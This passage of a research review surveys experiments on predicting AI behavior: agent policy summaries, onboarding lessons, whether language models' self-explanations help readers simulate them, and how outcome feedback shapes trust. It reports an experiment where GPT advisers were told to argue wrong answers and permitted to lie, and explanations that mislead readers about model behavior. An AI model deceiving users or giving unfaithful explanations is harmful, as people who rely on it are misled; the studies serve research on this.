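Another group saw helpful examples and heat maps showing which parts of each picture had most influenced the AI. This group predicted 44 percent of the AI's errors but only 79 percent of its correct answers. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8 to 55.0 percent.

The result depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, people would predict about 80 percent of its answers without help and 75 percent with it. The help would improve their predictions overall only if the AI was right less than about 64 percent of the time. Users who most need to catch errors might still want the help, even if it made their predictions less accurate overall.

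The heat maps seem to have produced most of the benefit. Across all the groups, people who saw examples predicted no better than people who did not. Well-chosen examples worked better than random ones, but only when the AI was right. They may have shown people what an unfamiliar kind of object looks like, which would help them predict the AI's label when it is correct. Yang and colleagues also chose new examples for every picture, based on the label the AI had already given it, and never tested whether people who had seen examples could later predict the AI without them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people learned anything they could use on a new picture.

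### Summaries of an agent's behavior

An agent that plays a game or drives a car makes thousands of decisions in a row, far too many for anyone to watch. A policy summary shows people a few short clips that should convey the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in every situation. Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, from 2018, selects the moments when the agent's choice matters most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of importance:

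I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Here s is a situation, a is an action, and Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward after taking that action. The formula subtracts the estimate for the worst action from the estimate for the best. For example, if a driving agent's estimates are 100 for braking before a crossing and 10 for speeding up, the moment has an importance of 90. On an empty road, where the estimates for its best and worst actions might be 100 and 98, the importance is only 2.

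The algorithm records the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of clips as a summary. Each new moment replaces the least important one in the summary if it is more important. Each clip also includes what happened just before and after. Because the most important moments often look alike, a variant compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This leaves room for less important but different scenes.

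*I Don't Think So* (2021) cites studies in which HIGHLIGHTS helped people understand what agents could do. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites an experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa in which people learned to anticipate an agent's actions after seeing enough examples, but never fully anticipated some of its behavior.

### Onboarding with patterns found in data

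Onboarding is training in where a system does well and badly, given before people use it. In a 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, participants had to put the lessons into words themselves, and half of them did so incorrectly. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated that step in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* and tested the result with real AI models.

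One task was to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The researchers first recorded how 25 people did this alone and with an AI's help. They converted each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar photographs, called regions, where people lost the most accuracy by using the AI when they shouldn't have or ignoring it when they should have used it.

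A language model wrote a description of each region from photographs inside and outside it. The algorithm then looked for photographs outside the region that fit the description and photographs inside it that fit poorly. The model used both sets to revise the description. For a region of empty highways at night, the first description mentioned the road, the darkness and the weather but not the lack of cars. After two revisions, the description included a clear and uncongested highway.

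In each lesson, participants judged a photograph from a region and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw a description of the region, more photographs from it, how accurate people and the AI were there, and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. Afterward they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

All participants, including those who had no lessons, first read a short "human-AI card" about the AI. For the traffic-light task, the card gave the AI's accuracy as 78 percent overall and 62 percent on photographs with one to four traffic lights. The experiment therefore measured what lessons add to such a card.

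In the other task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in both tasks. Each group had about 50 people.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
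| People with AI, after onboarding | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with AI and a recommendation on each case | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with AI, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (the paper's introduction gives 5.2). The difference was still statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but only just (p = 0.042). Participants who had onboarding also decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8.

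It is less clear which part of the onboarding helped. Another group, which practiced with feedback on photographs from regions found by a different method but saw no descriptions, scored 80.4 percent. Mozannar and colleagues note that this was not significantly better than no onboarding, and conclude that practice alone doesn't explain their result. But the two kinds of onboarding differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, so practice may account for much of the gain.

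### Why onboarding did not help with multiple-choice questions

Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons why onboarding added nothing in the second task. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people alone, and its explanations often signaled uncertainty. In one case, it wrote that it could not answer because the question didn't specify which president, which gave users a reason to be suspicious without any onboarding.

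The accuracy gap matters because knowing an AI's weakness helps users only if they can do better than the AI where it is weak, as with Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions. Users could plausibly do so with traffic lights, which people and the AI spotted about equally well, but this was much less likely with the multiple-choice questions.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other explanations. They first checked whether GPT-3.5's errors formed patterns worth teaching, using two measures:

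coverage = the model's errors in a group of questions / all its errors

error ratio = its wrong answers in the group / its right answers in the group

If a model makes 50 errors in total and gets 10 geometry questions wrong and 20 right, geometry has a coverage of 20 percent (10/50) and an error ratio of 0.5 (10/20). A lesson about a group with low coverage would prevent few errors, and one about a group with a low error ratio would often make people distrust correct answers. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5. All five mathematics subjects in the test met this minimum, as did two health subjects, which together accounted for 37 percent of the errors in health. A lack of patterns therefore does not explain why onboarding failed.

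But the 2023 method described these patterns poorly. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate how well each method's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The 2023 method scored 2.4 for mathematics and 2.7 for health. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored 4.5 and 3.5. The researchers consider descriptions that score 2 useless for teaching, and say those that score 3 often leave out something important.

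Stringham and colleagues also argue that team accuracy is the wrong test of whether people learned. Someone may know that the AI will probably fail on a question and still accept its answer because they can't solve it either. The researchers therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, before and after teaching them with the descriptions from the 2023 study. Eighteen participants got better at using the AI when it was right and avoiding it when it was wrong. The improvement was large compared with the differences between participants (0.88 standard deviations).

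This suggests the onboarding taught people something about GPT-3.5 that their team scores could not show. But the study had no group without onboarding, and participants answered the same 20 questions both times, so some of the gain may come from thinking about the questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because only two of six people in an online pilot had clearly understood the task.

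The lesson improved some forecasts and made others worse. Accuracy rose from 13 to 87 percent on questions about global facts and from 60 to 92 percent on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 percent on machine learning. Participants seem to have matched the moral and machine learning questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply, and learning where an AI fails is of little use to people who can't tell which of their own questions those descriptions cover.

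### When selected examples mislead

Useful teaching examples are rarely typical. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that measures of importance like the one in HIGHLIGHTS tend to pick out extreme behavior, from moments when a wrong action would have serious consequences. These examples help someone who wants to know whether a car will stop at a crossing, but show little of how it drives the rest of the time. *I Don't Think So* adds that two agents may act alike in the most important situations and so produce similar summaries, even if one is much better overall.

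Lessons about failures can also make users underestimate an AI. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time and its maker teaches users with five successes and five failures. Users who take these examples as typical will expect it to be right half the time. Vafa and colleagues found that wrong answers sway people more than right ones, which increases this risk. Stating the overall accuracy next to the examples, as the human-AI card did, should reduce the error, though none of these experiments tested whether it does.

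Another remedy is to select moments for more than their importance. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes video summaries that include the moments when the agent's predicted reward is highest and lowest, often because it is doing well or badly. These summaries would show viewers an agent's limits as well as its strengths, but still not how often each occurs.

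A company could also mislead users on purpose. Mozannar and colleagues (2021) warn that anyone who fabricates the AI's answers during teaching could teach workers any rule, including to rely on an untrustworthy AI. Users would have trouble noticing, because the examples would seem to confirm the false lesson.

### How far these results apply to current models

Most of this evidence predates current language models or does not concern language models. HIGHLIGHTS was built for agents trained by trial and error, Yang and colleagues studied an image classifier, and the 2021 teaching experiment used a simulated AI. The 2023 onboarding study used answers from GPT-3.5, and Stringham and colleagues reused them in their 2025 test with people. In the recent feed experiment, some algorithms used GPT-4o to score posts, but participants predicted rankings rather than a chatbot's answers.

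Better models may have fewer error patterns that users can be taught. Stringham and colleagues also examined several models on school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one requires. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five skills, and those skills accounted for 38 percent of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such skill, and it accounted for 11 percent. A lesson about that one skill would be easy to remember, but it would not warn users about the other 89 percent of GPT-4o's errors.

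## Experiments that test whether explanations make behavior predictable

Descriptions and example outputs tell users what a system does. An explanation gives a reason for one output, and users may apply that reason to other cases. Someone who learns that a bank's model refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low can predict that it would also refuse an otherwise identical applicant who earns less. To test whether explanations help in this way, researchers ask people, or language models in their place, to predict a system's outputs with and without explanations.

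The tests take two forms. In forward simulation, participants see a new input and predict the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the system's output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input, as in the loan example.

Forward simulation is too easy if participants can read the explanation for the case they have to predict, because a sentence such as "the income is too low" gives away the answer. Counterfactual simulation largely avoids this problem because participants read the explanation for the original case and then predict the output for a changed version of it.

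### Early experiments with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both tests to compare five methods of explaining a model's outputs on text and tables. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with explanations and then predicted new outputs without explanations. The researchers found a clear benefit in very few cases. LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output, helped people predict outputs for tables, and a method that uses prototypes, or typical examples, helped in the counterfactual test. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones would help.

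Forgetting may have hidden some of the benefit in the forward test. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a later experiment that alternated between teaching and testing to reduce this problem.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments on models simple enough for people to see how they work. The 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed weights and added up the results. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either the whole calculation or only the price. The researchers made sure that every version gave the same prices, so any difference in behavior came from how they presented the model.

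In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's price for each of 12 apartments, then saw its price and gave their own. Those who could see the two-feature calculation guessed the model's prices best, but they did not follow the model significantly more closely when doing so would have helped. The model badly mispriced the last two apartments, which had unusual features such as three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Participants who saw a calculation were worse at correcting these mistakes than participants who saw only the price.

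Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why seeing a model's calculation made its mistakes harder to catch. People who guess the model's price accurately may stay close to that guess when they set their own price, or the calculation may distract them from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment had no guessing step and still found the effect, so the first reason can't fully explain it. The harm disappeared when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. It also did not appear in the third experiment, where participants set their own price before they saw the model. Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better, even when the calculation was short enough to do by hand.

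### When language models explain themselves

A language model's calculations are too long to show a user, but the model can write out reasons for its answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people can predict a model's answers from these explanations. Suppose a model answers yes to the question "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, that answer is correct, but the explanation misled the reader about how the model would behave.

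Researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, because people in a mostly Muslim country don't commonly eat pork. That explanation implies that pork belly would also be hard to find there, but when the researchers asked about it, GPT-4 answered no.

Chen and colleagues measured how often an explanation leads readers to the right prediction:

precision = follow-up questions where the reader's inference matches the model's answer / follow-up questions where the reader can infer an answer

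On yes/no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4, both now old models. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent, but readers could skip any question that the explanation did not settle, and they skipped about four in ten. Users often have to act even when an explanation leaves the question unsettled.

The experiment had no group that predicted the answers without explanations, so these percentages do not measure how much the explanations helped. But readers did rely on the explanations. When the researchers made the models justify an answer the models had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 percent.

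Annotators also rated how plausible each explanation was, judging its facts and logic. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02, where 1 is a perfect correlation), although different annotators' ratings correlated at about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make the model more predictable.

Free-text answers are harder to test, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into separate points and had annotators check whether those points appeared in the model's answer to a related input. For GPT-4 Turbo, 81 to 89 percent of the points appeared when the task was summarizing news, but only 51 to 59 percent when it was giving medical suggestions. A small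 change in a medical question can greatly change the advice. For example, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but tell them to stop taking a caffeine supplement if they mention one.

The score for summaries is less impressive than it looks because the explanations named elements, such as the key event, that readers would expect in a news summary anyway. The medical score is uncertain because GPT-4 Turbo also did the splitting and made mistakes in 13 of 30 medical explanations.

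### What 28 readers gained from explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared people's predictions with and without the model's explanations, which the 2023 study had not done. Their 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models often. In the first phase, participants read a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. They had to choose yes or no every time, even if they were guessing.

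In one example, GPT-4 had answered that you can't replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. Its explanation mentioned that Oscars have a different shape and weight, that they are awards, and that the game would damage them. The follow-up question was whether you could use the Oscars if someone altered them to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The first reason suggests that the answer might change, but the other two suggest that it might not.

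The researchers created the follow-up questions in seven ways, and participants made 100 predictions for each type in each phase.

| How the follow-up question differed | Correct without explanations (%) | Correct with explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added supporting facts | 76 | 82 |
| Replaced a key term with a similar or broader one | 76 | 80 |
| Changed a premise, as with the altered Oscars | 36 | 40 |
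| Made a word such as "some" or "most" stronger or weaker | 82 | 84 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| All questions | 61.4 | 63.4 |

The overall gain of 2 percentage points amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If every prediction were independent, the standard error of the gain would be:

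√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points

The 95 percent confidence interval would then run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. Even the 6-point gain on questions with added facts is about one standard error, because it was measured on just 100 predictions in each phase.

The predictions were not independent. Participants seem to have judged the same questions in both phases, which makes the comparison more precise, but each person made many predictions and each starting question had seven follow-ups, which makes it less precise. Even without that loss of precision, a net gain of 14 would be statistically significant only if no more than about 50 of the 700 predictions had changed between right and wrong. Hong and Roth do not report how many did.

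The paper's abstract nevertheless states that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models. Another phrase in the paper, "modest and uneven improvements", fits the human data better. The experiment does not establish whether explanations helped these readers, and the paper lists low statistical power for small effects among its limitations. Researchers would need about 9,000 independent predictions in each phase to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points.

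Participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. On a scale where 3 meant "moderately confident", 4 "confident" and 5 "very confident", their average confidence went from 3.21 to 4.38. An increase that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but practice or a second look at the questions may account for part of it, because everyone saw the explanations in the second phase and no group repeated the task without them. Participants ended up more than "confident" on average but still got over a third of their predictions wrong.

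The explanations did little to correct participants' wrong expectations on questions with a changed premise. Participants scored only 36 percent on these questions at first, so they would have done better by reversing every prediction. With explanations, they still scored below 50 percent. Their comments suggest this was partly because the explanations covered the original question and often did not address the changed condition.

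Hong and Roth use one participant's comment to illustrate how a persuasive detail in an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The participant had read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. An explanation helped most when it stated a rule that applied to the follow-up question and GPT-4 followed that rule.

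### When the reader is a language model

Explanations seem to help much more when another language model reads them. Hong and Roth gave similar tasks to two models, and explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 points for the stronger GPT-4.1.

Most of this difference from the human result comes from the scoring, which counted a model's declining to guess as a wrong answer. In one typical comparison, explanations raised GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 66 to 81 percent. But the share of questions it answered also rose, from 77 to 92 percent, and its accuracy on those questions rose only from 86 to 88 percent. People had to answer every question, so explanations could not raise their accuracy by getting them to answer more.

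Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test with no human readers and 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, whose makers have since released newer models. Most questions concerned real records. For instance, a model had to judge from a short profile whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon quit. One of the seven datasets contained moral dilemmas about which people a car should hit. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted how each model would answer a second question that differed from the first in at most two details. For 7,000 pairs of questions, the predictors made each prediction once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it.

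A predictor that is already right 90 percent of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the normalized gain is 0.10/0.30, or one third, meaning that the explanations removed a third of the errors. A rise from 90 to 93 percent gives a gain almost as large, 0.3, although it adds only 3 correct predictions per hundred.

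For the 18 models, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. By the same formula, the participants in Hong and Roth's experiment gained 0.020/0.386, or about 5 percent, with a rough confidence interval from −8 to 18 percent. People may therefore benefit less than language models do, but the human data are too imprecise to prove it, and the two experiments used different questions.

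Depending on the model, between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The smallest models had the highest rates, while leading ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were at about 6 to 8 percent.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A user who relied on this explanation would have wrongly predicted that it would continue straight again.

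Explanations also helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average normalized gain was 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for questions about diabetes. This matters for people who delegate choices to an AI, because the dilemmas were the only questions in the study that asked what to do and had no correct answer. But this is only one dataset, and dilemmas about car crashes may not resemble decisions about money or travel.

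Randomness in the models' answers explains some, but not most, of the remaining error. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues calculated that a perfect predictor would have reached a normalized gain of 78 percent, while the actual gain from the explanations was 36 percent. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91 and 35 percent.

### What the explanations tell a reader

An explanation can improve readers' predictions of a model's behavior without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. If an explanation reminds readers that age is a risk factor for heart disease, it will help them predict the behavior of any model that has learned this.

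To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better in every family, but only slightly. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with another family's. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations from a model without that knowledge still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

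In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5 mini predict language models' answers to questions about short passages of text. Seeing the reasoning that Llama 3 8B wrote before answering one question improved predictions of its answers to other questions about the same passage by 24 points, and improved predictions of two other models' answers by 18 points on average.

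In this second study, reasoning that a model wrote before its answer raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterward raised it by only 3 to 4. The 2023 and January 2026 studies had found no clear difference between the two, so this result may depend on the task. Readers can learn about a passage from a model's reasoning about it, for example that the passage never mentions the institution in the next question.

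Quoting the one sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, but when a language model rewrote the same kind of evidence as fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that more plausible explanations are no better than less plausible ones at helping readers predict a model.

If an explanation improves users' predictions, it makes little difference to them whether it reflects the model's knowledge of itself or general knowledge. The distinction matters more when a model behaves unusually, which is when users most need an explanation. For example, general knowledge about heart disease would not help anyone predict the behavior of a model that had learned to ignore age.

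### Explanations that reassure

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of a forecasting program rather than a language model's explanations of itself. The program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and a standard method called SHAP calculated how much each input contributed to the forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned these numbers into written explanations, which had scored well for quality in an earlier study.

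The same two language models also served as readers, making 2,730 judgments in five experiments. In the comparisons below, both groups of readers had SHAP's numbers, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of adding prose.

| Task | Correct without prose (%) | Correct with prose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how far off a forecast is | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| The same task, repeated with a placebo group | 45.0 | 47.9 |
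| Predict how a forecast changes when the main inputs change | 53.3 | 57.9 |
| Judge a new forecast after studying five examples | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Flag forecasts based on false data | 30.0 | 15.0 |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but the researchers had only 60 weeks of forecasts, and their confidence intervals do not rule out a moderate benefit. Only the third task was counterfactual simulation. In the first, second and fourth, people forecast how accurate the program was.

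The placebo group in the second experiment read prose about a different week. They did about as well as participants who read prose about the right week (45.8 compared with 47.9 percent) and were about as confident (3.90 compared with 3.95 out of 5). Participants who read no prose had an average confidence of 3.81. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of an explanation raises confidence, whatever its content.

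The evidence for this is thin. Confidence rose by only about a tenth of a point, and for the placebo group the rise just missed statistical significance. In the first experiment, adding prose to the numbers did not significantly raise confidence. By comparison, confidence rose by more than a full point among Hong and Roth's human participants.

The last row shows the strongest result. The researchers falsified past electricity use so that it was far too low in cold seasons and far too high in warm ones. This made the program's forecasts unreliable, but the prose described them as if the data made sense. The readers in this experiment were machines, and those given the prose flagged half as many of these forecasts as those without it. They also approved slightly more of the sound forecasts, 98.3 percent compared with 95.0, so the prose seems to have made them more willing to approve any forecast.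 As with the apartments, extra detail about a model made large mistakes harder to catch.

### Whether machine readers can stand in for people

Most of the recent evidence on self-explanations comes from language models that read other models' explanations and predict what those models will do. A study can collect tens of thousands of these predictions at little cost, which would have solved the sample-size problem in Hong and Roth's human study. But the results apply to users only if the models react to explanations as people do.

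Hong and Roth compared language models' yes/no predictions with people's on the same questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions matched people's 60.1 percent of the time without explanations and 59.1 percent with them, while random guessing would match half the time. The more capable GPT-4.1 came no closer to people's predictions, with reported rates averaging about 57 percent.

Agreement of 59 percent is about what one would expect if the model's mistakes had nothing to do with people's. With explanations, people were right about 63 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on about 85 percent of the questions it chose to answer. Two unrelated predictors with these accuracies would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

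0.63 × 0.85 + 0.37 × 0.15 ≈ 0.59

This calculation is rough because the 85 percent comes from a larger set of questions, but it suggests that a language model's errors poorly predict which explanations will mislead people.

Earlier comparisons were more encouraging. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.49 compared with 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Limpijankit and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on summaries, though somewhat less well on medical suggestions.

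The difference probably comes from the task. In those two studies, annotators judged what an explanation logically implied or whether a point appeared in a text. Language models do well at reading tasks like these, which have fairly clear rules. Hong and Roth's participants had to predict GPT-4's behavior, and could draw on their own ideas about how such systems work. Language models may therefore be poor substitutes for users even if they can replace careful annotators.

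Poché and colleagues found a second problem, which is that a language model may not need the explanation because it can do the task itself. In one of their tests, language models predicted how a program would sort short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. Some explanations associated dentists with terms such as "teeth", while others indicated only that terms such as "professor" counted against that label. The average score was 0.712 with either kind. Explicitly telling the models to imitate the program generally made their predictions worse. Explanations helped most when the models could not easily do the task alone because the categories, such as anger and annoyance, were hard to tell apart.

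These models were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so larger ones may make more use of explanations. When predictors do ignore explanations, an experiment should miss a real benefit more often than it shows a false one. Mayne and colleagues compare their predictors' performance with and without explanations, so a predictor that ignored them would lower the measured gain. Lukassen and colleagues found no benefit in their first four experiments, but this result is more open to doubt because readers that ignored the prose would have produced it too. In the fifth experiment, however, the readers clearly did respond to the prose.

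Developers might still use language models to choose which explanations to test on people. A model is suitable for this if the same explanations help both it and people, even if their predictions differ. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes this standard and compares the average performance of people and trained algorithms given the same explanations, including those in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

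Hong and Roth's data give little support for using language models even in this limited way. People gained most on questions with added facts, where GPT-4.1 gained only 1 to 2 points because it already predicted those answers well. But the estimates of people's gains were too uncertain to rank the question types, so a larger human study could still show that people and GPT-4.1 benefit from the same explanations.

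Researchers could run such a study with Mayne and colleagues' pairs of questions, on which language models have already shown a gain. One group of people would read each model's own explanations, a second would read explanations of unrelated answers, and a third would read none. Nobody would see the correct predictions during the study, since that feedback alone might improve their forecasts. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much of any rise in confidence comes from simply having something to read.

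## Experiments with feedback after each case

People who see results after each case can check their expectations of an AI system against what it did. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments on whether people learn from such results. People came to follow a reliable AI adviser more often than an unreliable one when they saw the correct answer after each conversation, but followed both about equally often when they didn't.

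### An adviser that is always right or always wrong

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, both now old models. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

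In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants then switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right (%) | Right half the time (%) | Always wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, unsure of their last answer | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
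| 2: 128 students, unsure of their last answer | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3: students sure of a correct answer, conversation | Yes | 67 | not tested | 21 |
| 3: the same, conversation | No | 38 | not tested | 48 |
| 3: the same, one-line hint | Yes | 25 | not tested | 6 |
| 3: the same, one-line hint | No | 19 | not tested | 16 |
| 4: online participants, GPT-5 as adviser | Yes | 90 | 55 | not tested |
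| 4: online participants, a person as adviser | Yes | 51 | 45 | not tested |

The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest evidence about feedback because the researchers decided at random who received it. For the last question, they used the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Students who had received feedback followed the adviser with the perfect record far more often than the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, students followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

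Feedback also made students more likely to follow bad advice. Two-thirds of those who had seen the adviser proved right four times gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38 percent of those who had seen no results. Students had some reason to defer to the adviser, since 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. But they could not tell from four good results that the fifth piece of advice would be bad.

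People without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when an adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 83 percent of the time if it was the always-right adviser and 53 percent of the time if it was the always-wrong one. Afterward they estimated that the always-wrong adviser had made more errors. Yet on the last question they followed each adviser about 90 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer in a particular case, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

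Even with feedback, people's opinion of the adviser did not reliably predict whether they took its advice. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 percent took its advice on the last question. They were so unsure of their own answers that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. Someone who has seen a shopping assistant give bad advice may therefore not realize that it is steering them toward certain products.

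### Hints and human advisers

Some students in the third experiment had no conversation with the AI and only read a line stating which answer it considered correct. These hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but a good record still made the hints more persuasive when students received feedback. Jones and colleagues found no clear sign that a good record helped more in conversations than with hints. People may have learned how well the AI's answers predicted the truth without forming a relationship with it.

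In the fourth experiment, 263 people received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them received feedback. GPT-5 was much more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one, but a human adviser's record made little difference. This may be because a good record couldn't make up for the human advisers' poor explanations, so the result doesn't show that people pay less attention to a human's record. The human advisers had to argue for assigned answers, often without understanding them. Even when they argued for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

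Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people mostly lose it rather than gain it. When GPT-5 disagreed with people in the first conversation, before it had any record, 83 percent switched to its answer, compared with 50 percent for human advisers. After GPT-5 had given four correct answers, 90 percent switched, which was not a significant increase. However, GPT-5 was arguing for the correct answer more often in the first conversations than in the last ones. In a fairer comparison that the researchers added later, a good record raised the share who switched from 74 to 90 percent. The third experiment also suggests that people can gain trust, since students followed the always-right adviser much more often when they had seen its results.

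The experiments covered only five short conversations in one session, and months of use might teach people more. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and three of the four samples were psychology students at one American university. The adviser argued for wrong answers on purpose, while most AI errors are unintended.

The difficulty of the questions may matter most. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard, and the students in the first two experiments got 49 percent right, no better than guessing, so they could rarely have caught the adviser's errors from their own knowledge. Someone who asks an AI about their own job would recognize more of its mistakes and might need less feedback.

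### Why more reliance barely improved people's forecasts

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared feedback with explanations. In two experiments, 1,511 people estimated the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate for each couple and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Half the participants learned after each revision whether the couple had matched. Everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy.

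The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved toward the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 percent and moves to 50 percent has given its advice a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person moved past the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

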